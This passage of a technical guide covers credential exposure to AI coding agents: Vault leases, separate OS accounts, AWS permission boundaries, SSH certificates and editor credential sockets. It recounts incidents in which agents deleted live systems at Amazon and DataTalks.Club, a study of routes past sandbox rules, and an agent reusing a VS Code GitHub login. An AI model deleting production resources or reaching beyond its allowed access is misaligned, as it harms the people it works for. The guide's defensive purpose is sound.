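A developer at the bookshop, Ann, can now run `vault read database/creds/debug-reader`. The request goes through these steps:

1. Ann has to authenticate, for instance through the company's single sign-on. Vault gives her a token that represents her session. A program can authenticate too, by presenting signed proof of the server or job it runs in.
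2. Vault compares the requested path with the policies attached to her token. If no policy allows the path, Vault refuses.
3. Vault connects to PostgreSQL and runs the template with a new user name and a random password.
4. Ann receives both, along with a *lease*, a record with its own identifier and expiry time. If the administrator has switched on audit logging, Vault logs the request and the reply, with the password in hashed form.
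5. When the lease expires, Vault withdraws the login's permissions and deletes it from the database.

An administrator can also end the lease early. Revoking Ann's token ends every lease she obtained with it, so after a theft nobody has to search her laptop for the database logins Vault gave her. A thief with an open session will also lose access to the table, because PostgreSQL checks permissions for each new query. With `VALID UNTIL` alone, that session would have kept its access.

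Vault creates a different user name for each request, so the database's log can show which login ran a query. Vault's log connects that login to Ann's token, but it can't show whether Ann or her agent made the request.

Vault can create AWS keys in much the same way, but it cannot revoke AWS's temporary session credentials before they expire. Moving a fixed password into Vault gives the company a log and one place to change the password, but anyone who has copied it can use it until someone changes it.

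A vault adds risks of its own. It holds an account that can create database users, so a break-in there would be worse than one on most laptops. If the vault stops working, applications that depend on it can't get new logins. A two-person shop might reasonably use its hosting provider's secret store instead of running its own vault.

### How much time a thief gets

Suppose a company replaces a key every *T* days, and a thief copies it at a random moment. The theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life, so on average half of that life remains:

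> average time left = *T* / 2

A key replaced every 90 days has 45 days left on average. A one-hour credential has 30 minutes left, which is 2,160 times less.

If a key is stolen at a random point in its lifetime *T*, the chance that it still works after a delay *d* is 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if *d* is longer than *T*. The second wave of the Nx attack came about two days after the first. By then, about 98% of keys replaced every 90 days would still have worked, while credentials that expire after an hour would not.

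On-demand logins give a thief less time than the 30 minutes suggests, because often there is no live login to steal. If Ann takes out two non-overlapping one-hour logins in an eight-hour day, a thief who breaks in at a random moment that day has a one in four chance of finding a live one. Averaged over all such thefts, including those when no login is live, the thief gets 7.5 minutes of access.

For standing keys, 45 days is often too optimistic because it assumes that someone replaces the key on schedule. Suppose every second replacement comes late, so that a key's life alternates between 90 and 270 days. A key that lasts longer gives a thief more days to find it, so a theft at a random time falls in a 270-day period three times out of four. The stolen key then stays valid for another 0.75 × 135 + 0.25 × 45 = 112.5 days on average.

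Many owners never replace the key at all. GitGuardian rechecked working secrets that it had found in public GitHub repositories, and its 2026 report gives the share that still worked:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

According to GitGuardian, nearly 70% of the 2022 group had still worked a year earlier. So fewer than one in ten of the keys that still worked then were disabled during 2025, even though anyone on the internet could read them.

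The sample excludes passwords and other secrets that GitGuardian can't test, and the owners of leaked keys may be unusually careless, so the sample doesn't show how long keys on a typical laptop last. GitGuardian says owners leave leaked keys active for fear of outages, since replacing a key can break any program that holds a copy. That explanation is plausible, and it supports using a vault, because a program that regularly requests new credentials has to handle replacement from the start.

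### What expiry cannot stop

An agent can do damage in much less than 30 minutes. If Ann's agent obtains a one-hour login and drops the `orders` table three seconds later, even a one-minute login would have been long enough. In Mitiga's case, the agent sent the AWS key out 82 seconds after reading it, so even a five-minute credential would still have been valid when it reached the attacker, though with little time left.

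Expiry therefore helps mainly against delayed use, such as when a thief returns two days later or someone finds a password in an old agent log. If the password is for a database login that expires after an hour, it will no longer work by then.

The login's scope limits immediate misuse. With `debug-reader`, the agent could read four columns for an hour but couldn't drop anything. If a login can change live data, the company can require a second person's approval each time Vault releases it, which the paid edition supports, or let only the deploy pipeline request it.

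An open vault session can cancel most of the benefit. When Ann signs in with Vault's command-line program, it saves her token by default in a readable file in her home folder, `~/.vault-token`. Her agent can use the token to run `vault read` as easily as she can. Unless an administrator has set a shorter limit, the token may last 32 days. A thief who takes it at a random moment can request new one-hour logins for 16 days on average, so the calculation above should use the token's lifetime.

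Malware already targets vaults. Expel lists Vault tokens among the things Mini Shai-Hulud steals, and Datadog Security Labs found a module in the worm's source code that collects secrets from HashiCorp Vault. ReversingLabs, summarising that analysis, writes that the worm can dump all the secrets stored there. However, a stolen token gives access only to the paths its policy allows. An earlier wave of Shai-Hulud used cloud logins to query AWS Secrets Manager and Azure Key Vault, according to Expel's *Stories from the SOC*.

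A 15-minute token reduces the problem. But if Ann's browser is still signed in to the company's single sign-on, the agent may be able to run `vault login` and get a new token without her typing anything. Requiring her to touch a hardware key at each sign-in would prevent this, provided she doesn't touch it out of habit. Tying the token to her network address protects against a remote thief but not an agent on the same laptop. A policy that prevents Ann's everyday session from getting production logins is more dependable.

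### A separate account for the agent

Someone with 150 secrets on a laptop, the average in GitGuardian's beta programme, won't move them all into a vault in an afternoon. In the meantime, the agent can run under another operating-system account. On Linux, Ann could set this up as follows:

```sh
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent
chmod 700 /home/ann              # only Ann may enter her home folder
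sudo -iu agent                   # start a fresh session as "agent"
cat /home/ann/.aws/credentials   # fails: Permission denied
```

Linux now blocks the agent from reading Ann's AWS keys, SSH keys and Vault token, whichever program it uses. The `-i` option starts a new login session, so the agent doesn't inherit environment variables from her terminal. The project has to move to a folder that both accounts can open, such as `/srv/shop`, and its `.env` file should contain only test logins. The new account must not have administrator rights. It shouldn't belong to the `docker` group either, because anyone in that group can normally start a container that reads the whole disk.

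If the agent changes the project's test script, perhaps because it followed a hidden instruction, and Ann then runs the tests under her own account, the script can read everything she can. She should run tests and install packages as `agent` too. A poisoned package like the Nx ones could then read only the secrets in the agent's account, perhaps the key for the language model and a GitHub token for one repository. It could still use the laptop's network connection. If Ann has opened a tunnel from her machine to the live database, other accounts on the laptop can normally connect through it too, though they would need a database password.

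A container gives a similar separation with less rearranging of files. By default, the agent can access only the host folders mounted into the container. People often undo this by mounting the whole home folder, or by passing in every environment variable to make a script run.

Even a correctly limited mount doesn't hide files inside the project. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) studied a scientific program whose compiler had to read source files that a coding agent was not supposed to see. Roy listed 15 ways the agent could reach such a file. The container blocked none of them, because the files were in the mounted project folder. Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox together blocked ten. The remaining five included using the version-control tool to retrieve a stored copy of the file. Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks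 and still did not block these five.

Roy ran only two of the 15 routes and worked out the rest from documentation and shell behaviour, all for a single set-up. The version-control route can also expose passwords. If somebody committed a `.env` file and later deleted it, the agent can still retrieve it from the project's history, so the owner has to revoke the password. Passwords are otherwise easier to protect than Roy's source files. His compiler needed those files to build the program, but the bookshop's code should build and pass its tests without the live database password, so the password can stay outside the project.

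A virtual machine isolates the agent more than a container does, because it has its own operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel. Mitiga recommends a disposable virtual machine for interview tests and other code from strangers. It starts with none of the developer's files, and deleting it removes anything the code installed inside it. But the first deployment failure inside it will probably be caused by missing AWS credentials, and copying `~/.aws` across to fix the error gives the agent the keys again.

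## Amazon's Cost Explorer outage and the DataTalks.Club deletion: agents using an engineer's cloud role

The permissions behind a developer's cloud keys determine how much damage an agent can do with them. At AWS, Amazon's cloud division, engineers usually work through a **role**, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session. An agent that runs commands in an engineer's terminal normally acts under the same role. Agents using an engineer's permissions deleted live systems at Amazon in December 2025 and at DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses, in February 2026.

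### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS tool that shows customers what they spend, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's account, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

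In a rebuttal published on February 20, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the event brief and the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but it did not say how long the event lasted or what Kiro had done. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, without giving a source, that Kiro replaced a stack in CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates a group of cloud resources from a template.

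The newspaper's sources also described a separate outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's agents. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened.

In March, reports linked AI tools to outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune wrote that an executive had proposed in an e-mail that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

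### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, which is right as far as permissions go. AWS checks the role behind a request but normally doesn't check which program sent it, so a script or an engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion in every case.

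All three were not necessarily equally likely to try. A conventional script deletes what its author told it to delete, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service to repair it. AWS made much the same point on its security blog in April 2026, two months after the rebuttal. It said that developers' roles carry broad permissions because human judgement is a safeguard, and that an agent with such a role works without that judgement and can make thousands of calls in seconds.

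Amazon, which sells Kiro, said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon has not released its internal report. Still, the two accounts are compatible on the main point, that the agent chose to delete the environment and the role allowed it to.

Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode that runs commands without asking at each step, though Kiro's *Privacy and security* specifies that unrecognised commands still need approval. The engineer may have used an older version with different defaults. Kiro advises users of its command-line version to turn off all approvals only in development or testing, and to use AWS credentials with minimal permissions when they do.

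After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. Reviewing each change is safer than reviewing access, because the reviewer can see a deletion before approving it. An agent granted an hour of access can still delete everything within that hour. Amazon's wording suggests that reviewers approve only the access. Quinn objects that either kind of review takes engineers' time, and that Amazon had recently laid off thousands of employees.

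### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, runs its servers alone, so he has no colleague to ask. He manages them with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a description in text files.

Terraform records the resources it manages in a **state file**. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and the live resources, then lists the changes Terraform would make. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the description again, including resources that already exist.

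On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new project's website to AWS. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he added the site to his existing Terraform project so that it could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate. He had also just changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

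At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `plan` and `apply`, and Terraform began to build a second copy of the whole platform. In Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that he expected five or six new resources but saw a list of about a hundred. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already creating them.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to use AWS's command-line tool to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder from the other computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced that evening's state file with the production one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

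The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and would remove them more cleanly. This would have been sensible with the earlier state file, but the production file had replaced it, so the command deleted the live database, the private network, the application servers, the load balancers and the login gateway.

The agent deleted the live database because the correct state file was restored in the middle of a clean-up, and because Grigorev's AWS credentials allowed the agent to delete whatever the file listed. Fortune gives a set-up mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but the missing state file only led to duplicates. `terraform destroy` normally lists the resources it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips that step.

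### The missing snapshots

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS backed it up every night at 2 a.m., so Grigorev at first expected only a short interruption. Then he found that the backups were gone too. AWS's database service deletes automated backups with the database unless the delete request is set to keep them, but it keeps manual snapshots. According to AWS support, the request had been set to delete everything.

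Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill, and support answered in 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he could not see in his own account, and he had not known that it kept such copies. While he waited, he had to consider that the older courses' data might be permanently lost. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, following a phone call and an internal escalation. One restored table contained 1,943,200 rows.

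The shared network was a poor choice even on cost alone. It saved him $5 to $10 a month, but the 10% support charge exceeds that once his monthly AWS bill is more than $50 to $100.

### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

AWS refuses every request that no policy allows. For a role, up to four kinds of policy limit what gets through:

- An *identity policy* is attached to the role and grants permissions, such as reading files or deleting databases.
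- A *permissions boundary* is a ceiling that an administrator sets for one role. It grants nothing by itself.
- A *session policy* is a ceiling for a single session, which whoever starts the session can set.
- An *organisation policy*, which AWS calls a service control policy, is a ceiling for every user and role in one or more of a company's accounts.

Any of these can also contain an explicit deny. If *I*, *B*, *S* and *O* stand for the sets of actions that the four policies allow, and *D* for everything that any of them denies, then:

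> permitted actions = (*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) minus *D*

To be allowed, an action must be in all four sets and not in *D*. If a role has no boundary or session policy, the formula omits that set. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* confirms that an explicit deny overrides any allow.

The formula has an exception for some resources, such as storage buckets, whose own policies can grant access directly. AWS warns that such a grant can sometimes allow a request even when a boundary or session policy doesn't. An administrator who wants to be sure that an agent can never do something should therefore explicitly deny the action instead of just not allowing it.

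### An engineer who may delete a stack and an agent that may not

Suppose the bookshop runs its live site as a CloudFormation stack called `shop-production` and a test copy as `shop-test`. CloudFormation uses a separate role for each stack to create and delete the servers and databases inside it. Ann's role, `shop-engineer`, allows every CloudFormation action. An administrator creates another role for agents, `shop-agent`, and hurriedly gives it a copy of Ann's identity policy. The administrator also attaches this permissions boundary:

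```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudformation:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": [
        "cloudformation:Describe*",
        "cloudformation:Get*",
        "cloudformation:List*"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudformation:*:*:stack/shop-production/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`NotAction` means "everything except", so the second statement denies every action on the live stack apart from reading it. Denying only `DeleteStack` would not fully protect the database, because an update can also delete it if the new template omits it.

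Ann now starts a session for the agent:

```sh
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-agent \
  --role-session-name ann-agent \
  --policy file://todays-task.json \
  --duration-seconds 3600
```

The file `todays-task.json` is the session policy. It allows the agent to read both stacks and update `shop-test`. AWS replies with temporary keys that last an hour, and Ann gives them to the separate operating-system account in which the agent runs. AWS would then treat four possible requests as follows:

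| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann deletes `shop-production` | Allows | None | None | Allows | Permitted |
| Agent deletes `shop-production` | Allows | Denies | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |
| Agent deletes `shop-test` | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |
| Agent updates `shop-test` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Permitted |

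If Ann forgets the session policy, the agent can delete the test stack but still not the live one. The boundary also limits later mistakes. If an administrator added `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, the permission to delete databases directly, to the agent's identity policy, the agent still couldn't use it, because the boundary allows only CloudFormation actions.

Putting the same boundary on Ann's own role would restrict her as well, so AWS recommends separate roles for agents. But developers choose which role their agent uses, which weakens this protection. If the agent runs under Ann's own account on the laptop, it could send the delete request as `shop-engineer`, perhaps even if she has no saved keys. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* describes a newer command, `aws login`, that gets command-line credentials from the developer's browser session.

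### Separate accounts for development and production

An AWS account is a container for resources, with its own users and roles. A role in one account has no access to another unless the second account grants it. If the bookshop keeps `shop-test` in a development account and `shop-production` in a production account, the agent could be an administrator in the development account without being able to touch the live site. Separate accounts are easier to get right than a boundary, because nobody has to list the live resources one by one.

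Separate accounts would have protected DataTalks.Club even with the wrong state file. Terraform can delete the resources listed in a state file only in accounts its credentials can access. If the agent had held credentials only for a development account, Terraform would have searched that account for the live database and found nothing to delete.

Separate accounts, like separate databases, don't keep an agent out of production if a production login is saved on the same laptop. The agent can switch accounts by setting a command-line option or an environment variable.

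Grigorev told Rootly that he would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but that the extra work was too much for one person. He has moved the new site into its own Terraform project, so a `destroy` there would not delete the courses. That protects against the same accident, but an agent with his credentials could still delete either project. Setting up a second account is mostly a one-time job, so even the small bookshop could manage it.

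### Temporary elevation and emergency access

Ann seldom needs to delete a production stack, so her everyday role shouldn't allow it. With *temporary elevation*, she requests a stronger role when a task requires it and gives a reason. A colleague approves the request, she gets the role for perhaps an hour, and a log records both names. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager work this way, and AWS publishes an open-source tool for the same purpose.

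During that hour, an agent in Ann's terminal would also have the stronger role. She should open the elevated session on another machine, or at least in an operating-system account that the agent can't use. Her request should include the exact commands or the Terraform plan, so that the colleague knows what changes they are approving.

Access can continue after the approval ends because AWS checks temporary keys by their own expiry time. A one-hour key that Ann obtains in the last minute of the approval can work for almost another hour. An administrator can block it sooner by adding an explicit deny for all sessions of that role that began before a certain time.

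Approval also fails when the approver is asleep or the sign-in service is down. For such cases, companies keep an *emergency access* account with administrator rights and a sign-in that doesn't depend on the usual system. They can keep its hardware key in a safe. Every use should set off an alarm, and someone should test the account occasionally to catch problems like an expired password before an outage.

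An outage is also when engineers are most tempted to let the agent fix things on its own, as they apparently did at Amazon. Read access is enough for the agent to help, as it is with corrections to live data. The agent can examine the live stack through `shop-agent`, and a person can run the repair in the emergency session.

### Deletion protection and backups

After the accident, Grigorev turned on deletion protection both in Terraform and in AWS. For the bookshop's database, the settings could look like this:

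```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  # engine, size and other settings omitted
  deletion_protection       = true
  delete_automated_backups  = false
  skip_final_snapshot       = false
  final_snapshot_identifier = "shop-final"

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy`, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete the database, but only while this block remains in the file, and it has no effect on other tools. `deletion_protection` is stronger because AWS itself rejects the deletion, whichever program requests it. If the deletion goes ahead anyway, the middle three settings keep the nightly backups and take a final snapshot.

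As Grigorev points out, someone can still switch these protections off from the command line. The error message that AWS returns for a protected database even includes instructions to disable the protection and try again, and an agent that tries to work around errors may follow them. The agent's role should therefore also lack `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, the permission needed to remove the protection, because deletion protection mostly prevents accidents if the agent can turn it off.

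Grigorev's new backups don't depend on Terraform. Each night at about 3 a.m., an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple count to check that the data is readable. It then stops the database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. He also exports the data to S3, AWS's file storage, with versioning on so he can recover deleted files.

The nightly restore is the best of these measures, because it tests whether the backup works. But everything is still in one AWS account. An agent with administrator rights there could delete the database, the restored copy and every version of the exported files. A backup in another account would survive that, as long as the first account's roles couldn't delete it. The export has also made it easy for Grigorev to load real student submissions on his own computer for experiments, so the data is now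 in his development environment, where an agent may read it.

He also moved the state file to S3, so he can no longer leave it behind when he changes laptops. But state files often contain database passwords in plain text, and an agent with access to that storage could find them. An agent that only edits Terraform's configuration files doesn't need the live state.

Grigorev now lets the agent prepare Terraform changes but reads every plan and runs every command himself. Someone reading a plan to delete the duplicates would have had a good chance of noticing the live database on the list. His credentials are still on the machine, though. He told Rootly that an agent shouldn't have access to a production database, but that he accepts the risk in his own case. Larger teams can have a deploy pipeline run Terraform, so that neither developers nor their agents need those credentials.

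### Telling an agent's calls from a person's

CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs requests, records the role and session behind each call. If Ann and her agent share a role, their entries look much the same. With the set-up above, the agent's calls appear under `shop-agent/ann-agent`, so an administrator can find them quickly. The agent can't disguise the role's name, because the administrator chose it. The session name is less reliable, because whoever starts the session normally chooses it.

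AWS offers another method for agents that connect through MCP, the standard for linking agents to outside tools. When a request goes through an MCP server that AWS runs, AWS adds two marks to it, one showing that it came through such a server and the other showing which one. Policies can test for these marks, as AWS explained in March 2026, so one role could allow Ann to delete files but refuse the same request when it comes through the server. CloudTrail shows the server's name in the fields for the caller, the source address and the program. Administrators must turn on logging for *data events* to see these calls, because CloudTrail doesn't record them by default.

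A company that runs its own MCP server can have it attach tags such as `AccessType: AI` when it starts a session. CloudTrail records the tags at the start of the session, and an investigator can use the session's name to match later calls to them. These tags are less dependable than AWS's marks, because anyone who can change the server's code can change or remove them.

Neither method covers an agent that skips MCP and runs `aws s3 rm` in a shell. AWS acknowledges in its April post that such a request uses the developer's ordinary credentials and carries no mark, so a policy that denies deletion only to marked requests lets it through. This is a large gap because coding agents use the shell constantly. CloudTrail records which program sent a request and, according to Wiz, how that program obtained its credentials. But an agent and a person who both use AWS's command-line tool with the same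 login would leave the same entry, and a program can send false information about itself.

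## Remote development hosts: SSH, RDP and WinRM logins that an agent inherits

Some developers run their agent on a separate machine, partly to keep it away from the logins on their laptop. In early 2026, Gabriel Huang ran OpenClaw, an agent that works around the clock, on a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer). The agent had a GitHub token for only the repository it needed. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) shows that the agent could still copy his other private repositories whenever his editor was connected to the Pi.

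### How the editor supplied a broader login

Huang worked on the Pi through Remote-SSH, an extension for the VS Code editor that lets a developer edit files and run commands on another computer. On February 2 he used it to start a program inside tmux, which keeps terminal sessions running after the user disconnects. He then closed VS Code and asked OpenClaw to copy an unrelated private repository from inside the tmux session. The attempt failed. When he later reconnected VS Code and repeated the request, the agent copied the repository and listed its three files.

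The login came from a VS Code convenience feature. While VS Code is connected, it keeps a *socket* open on the remote machine, a file through which programs exchange messages. It also sets an environment variable in its terminals, `GIT_ASKPASS`, that points to a small helper program. According to Git's documentation, when Git needs a user name and password and has no other source for them, it runs this program first. The helper sends the request through the socket, and VS Code returns the developer's own GitHub login.

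The tmux session had copied these variables when Huang started it, and it kept them after he disconnected. With VS Code closed, the helper tried the old socket and got the error "connection refused". On Linux this error normally means the socket file still exists but no program is listening, although Huang concludes that the socket no longer existed. When he reconnected, VS Code reused the server it had left running on the Pi, so the old address worked again.

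Huang demonstrated this on one computer and tested only read access. But VS Code also uses its GitHub login to upload changes, so the agent could probably have changed those repositories too. If one of them deploys new code automatically, the agent would have had a way into production.

### Closing the socket

Huang suggests signing out of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant whose login VS Code was using, on any host where an agent runs. He calls this the most direct fix, though it means losing Copilot there. He also suggests keeping agents and development on different machines, or at least remembering that the agent has wider access while VS Code is connected. Finally, he suggests using the menu command "Connect to Host", which he says starts a fresh server. He admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and earlier in the post he says the same command restored the agent's access.

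Coder's *Using and Configuring GIT_ASKPASS in VS Code* describes two other options, the settings `git.useIntegratedAskPass` and `github.gitAuthentication`, which turn off the editor's built-in Git login. Coder, which sells hosted development environments, needed them for a different problem in a browser-based version of the editor. They would probably have worked for Huang and let him keep Copilot, but he didn't try them.

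The other option is to run the agent under a separate operating-system account. VS Code put the socket in `/run/user/1000`, which on most Linux systems only its owner and the administrator can enter. The agent would also need its own tmux session, because Huang's session runs with his permissions. Starting tmux outside VS Code would keep the variables out of the session, but any process running under his account could still find and use the socket.

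A container may not help, because editors make similar connections into containers. In *Git Credential Helper in Dev Container*, a Cursor user reports an error from such a socket inside a container.

### Attacks across a Remote-SSH connection

*VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas* (Ptacek, 2025) describes how Remote-SSH downloads a server program to the remote machine. The program can edit any file the user can, start shells and keep itself running. Ptacek, who works for the hosting company Fly.io, would be "a little nervous" about this on development servers and "apoplectic" if someone did it in production during an incident.

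The connection can also carry an attack back to the laptop. In August 2025 the security company Calif described a test in which it had broken into only one server, apparently isolated from the rest of the client's network. A developer was using Cursor on that server, and Calif could compromise the developer's machine through the connection. OffSeq's *Vibe Hacking* reproduces Calif's summary, which attributes the problem to the Remote-SSH extension that Cursor inherited from VS Code. If an agent on such a server follows an attacker's instructions, the credentials on the laptop may also be at risk.

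VPNCentral's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* describes an attack in the other direction, from laptop to server, reported by the researcher Suman Kumar Chakraborty. When a developer connects, VS Code writes a set-up script to a temporary folder on the laptop, sends it to the server and runs it there. Malware on the laptop can change the script before it is sent. A second login factor doesn't prevent this, because the developer has logged in themselves. An agent running under the developer's account can normally write to the same folder. According to Chakraborty, Microsoft closed his report, saying the product was behaving as designed.

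### A background agent on Windows

Rockford Lhotka had the opposite problem, an agent with too few credentials. He travels a lot, and *SSH Is Not a Desktop* (Lhotka, 2026) describes how he first used SSH to control Claude Code on two Windows desktops in his office. Git on Windows usually opens a sign-in window when it needs a GitHub login, but an SSH session can't display one, so he created a GitHub key without a passphrase. GitHub's command-line tool had similar trouble with the Windows credential store, and Lhotka mentions an option that saves its token in a plain file instead, with a warning about the risk.

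In September 2026 Lhotka moved to Remote Control, a Claude Code feature that lets users run sessions on their own computer from a phone or browser. Help Net Security's *Anthropic brings Claude Code to mobile devices* (2026) explains that the computer makes only outgoing connections and Anthropic's servers relay the messages. A firewall that blocks incoming connections therefore doesn't stop it, and the user's Claude account becomes another way to give the machine commands. In *Claude Code Remote Control Server*, Lhotka (2026) writes that his sessions have everything he has, including database tools and access to his Kubernetes cluster.

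Lhotka wanted this server to start after a reboot with nobody logged in. Windows can run a scheduled task under a user's account without storing the password, using an *S4U* logon. Such a session can't use Credential Manager or log in to other Windows machines as the user. These limits are useful for an agent, but they don't protect keys in ordinary files, such as Lhotka's GitHub key.

Then saved logins began to fail on both desktops. Windows encrypts them with a component called DPAPI, whose keys depend on how the user signs in. On one desktop, Windows had created new keys after the task first ran and could no longer read anything encrypted with the old ones. In *Fixing My Remote Control Server Sign-in Problems*, Lhotka (2026) blames the S4U logon but says he doesn't fully understand the internals. His solution was to let Windows store his password and log the task on with it. When he published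 the post on October 8, he had used this setup for a few days without any credential errors.

With Lhotka's stored password, the background session can open the same DPAPI keys he can, so an agent in it may be able to use his saved tokens and browser logins. He leaves this out of his list of trade-offs, which includes the risk that an administrator could extract the password and the nuisance that the task stops working when the password changes. He accepts the first on his own desktops but would think harder about it on a shared machine.

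A separate Windows account for the agent would avoid most of the problem. Windows could store that account's password, and DPAPI would decrypt only the secrets saved under that account. A separate account matters more on a company network, because a session that logs on with an employee's password can usually log in to the company's servers too.

### What each protocol leaves behind

Developers and administrators mostly use three protocols to work on another machine. **SSH** (Secure Shell) provides an encrypted command line and is standard on Linux. **RDP** (Remote Desktop Protocol) shows the desktop of a Windows machine. **WinRM** (Windows Remote Management) runs PowerShell commands on a Windows machine.

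Many companies join their Windows machines to a *domain*, a group of machines with centrally managed user accounts. Domains use *Kerberos*, a system in which a user signs in once and receives tickets that prove their identity to each server. Programs in the user's session can use these tickets without asking for a password.

| Protocol | On the machine the user connects from | On the machine the user connects to |
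|---|---|---|
| SSH | Private keys; unlocked keys in ssh-agent | With agent forwarding, a socket that can use those keys |
| RDP | `.rdp` files, saved passwords, Kerberos tickets | By default, the user's credentials |
| WinRM | Kerberos tickets | By default nothing reusable; with CredSSP, the user's password |

An agent running on Ann's laptop can therefore inherit a login through what is in the middle column, and one running on a remote host that she connects to can inherit a login through what is in the last column.

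There appears to be no well-documented incident in which a coding agent damaged a production system through RDP or WinRM. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* describes its cases as wiped drives, dropped production tables and an outage at AWS. The lack of reports is less reassuring for WinRM than for RDP, because an agent that works mainly with text can use WinRM with a single line of PowerShell but would find RDP awkward. Incidents may also go unreported or not be traced to an agent, since companies seldom publish accidents on internal servers and server logs would normally show the developer's name.

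### SSH keys, forwarding and certificates

An SSH private key stays on the laptop, and each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts. To log in, the laptop signs a message with the private key and the server checks the signature. The keys don't expire, so a stolen private key works until somebody removes the matching public key from every server.

*Agent forwarding* lets Ann log in from one remote machine to another without copying her key off her laptop. The "agent" here is ssh-agent, the program that holds her unlocked keys. SSH creates a socket on the first machine and sends login requests back through it to her laptop for signing. Until she disconnects, a coding agent running under her account on the first machine can also use the socket to log in wherever she can.

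Setting `ForwardAgent no` on the laptop prevents this, although Huang found that it has no effect on VS Code's own socket. If Ann needs to go through an intermediate machine, she can use `ssh -J jump-host shop-live`. Her laptop then logs in to the live server over an encrypted connection that the intermediate machine only relays, so that machine never gets a socket.

Version 10.1 of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, moved these sockets from the shared `/tmp` folder to the user's home folder so that a restricted program with access to `/tmp` would not automatically be able to use someone's keys (Openwall, 2025). This helps with a sandboxed coding agent only if the sandbox blocks the home folder. Since version 10.0, a developer can also delete all the keys loaded in ssh-agent by sending it a signal, according to OpenSSH's release notes. This is worth doing before a coding agent starts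 work.

A company can replace permanent keys with *SSH certificates*. A certificate is a statement, signed with the company's own key, that a certain public key may log in to certain accounts for a limited time. An administrator could issue one to Ann like this:

```sh
ssh-keygen -s company_ca -I ann -n shopadmin -V +1h \
  -O no-agent-forwarding -O source-address=10.20.0.5 \
  ann_key.pub
```

This certificate lets Ann log in as `shopadmin` for one hour, only from 10.20.0.5, and without agent forwarding. The servers need one setting, `TrustedUserCAKeys`, which specifies the company key to trust. The administrator must also delete Ann's old public keys from the servers, or her permanent key will keep working without a certificate.

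A secrets vault can hold the company's key and sign certificates on request. As with database logins, this doesn't help much if the coding agent can request a certificate through Ann's open vault session.

OpenSSH 10.1 removes a certificate from ssh-agent about five minutes after it expires, but SSH connections that are already open continue. Some developers turn on connection sharing, which saves time by sending new commands through an existing connection. A coding agent running under the same account could use that connection long after the certificate has expired.

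### Protecting an RDP login

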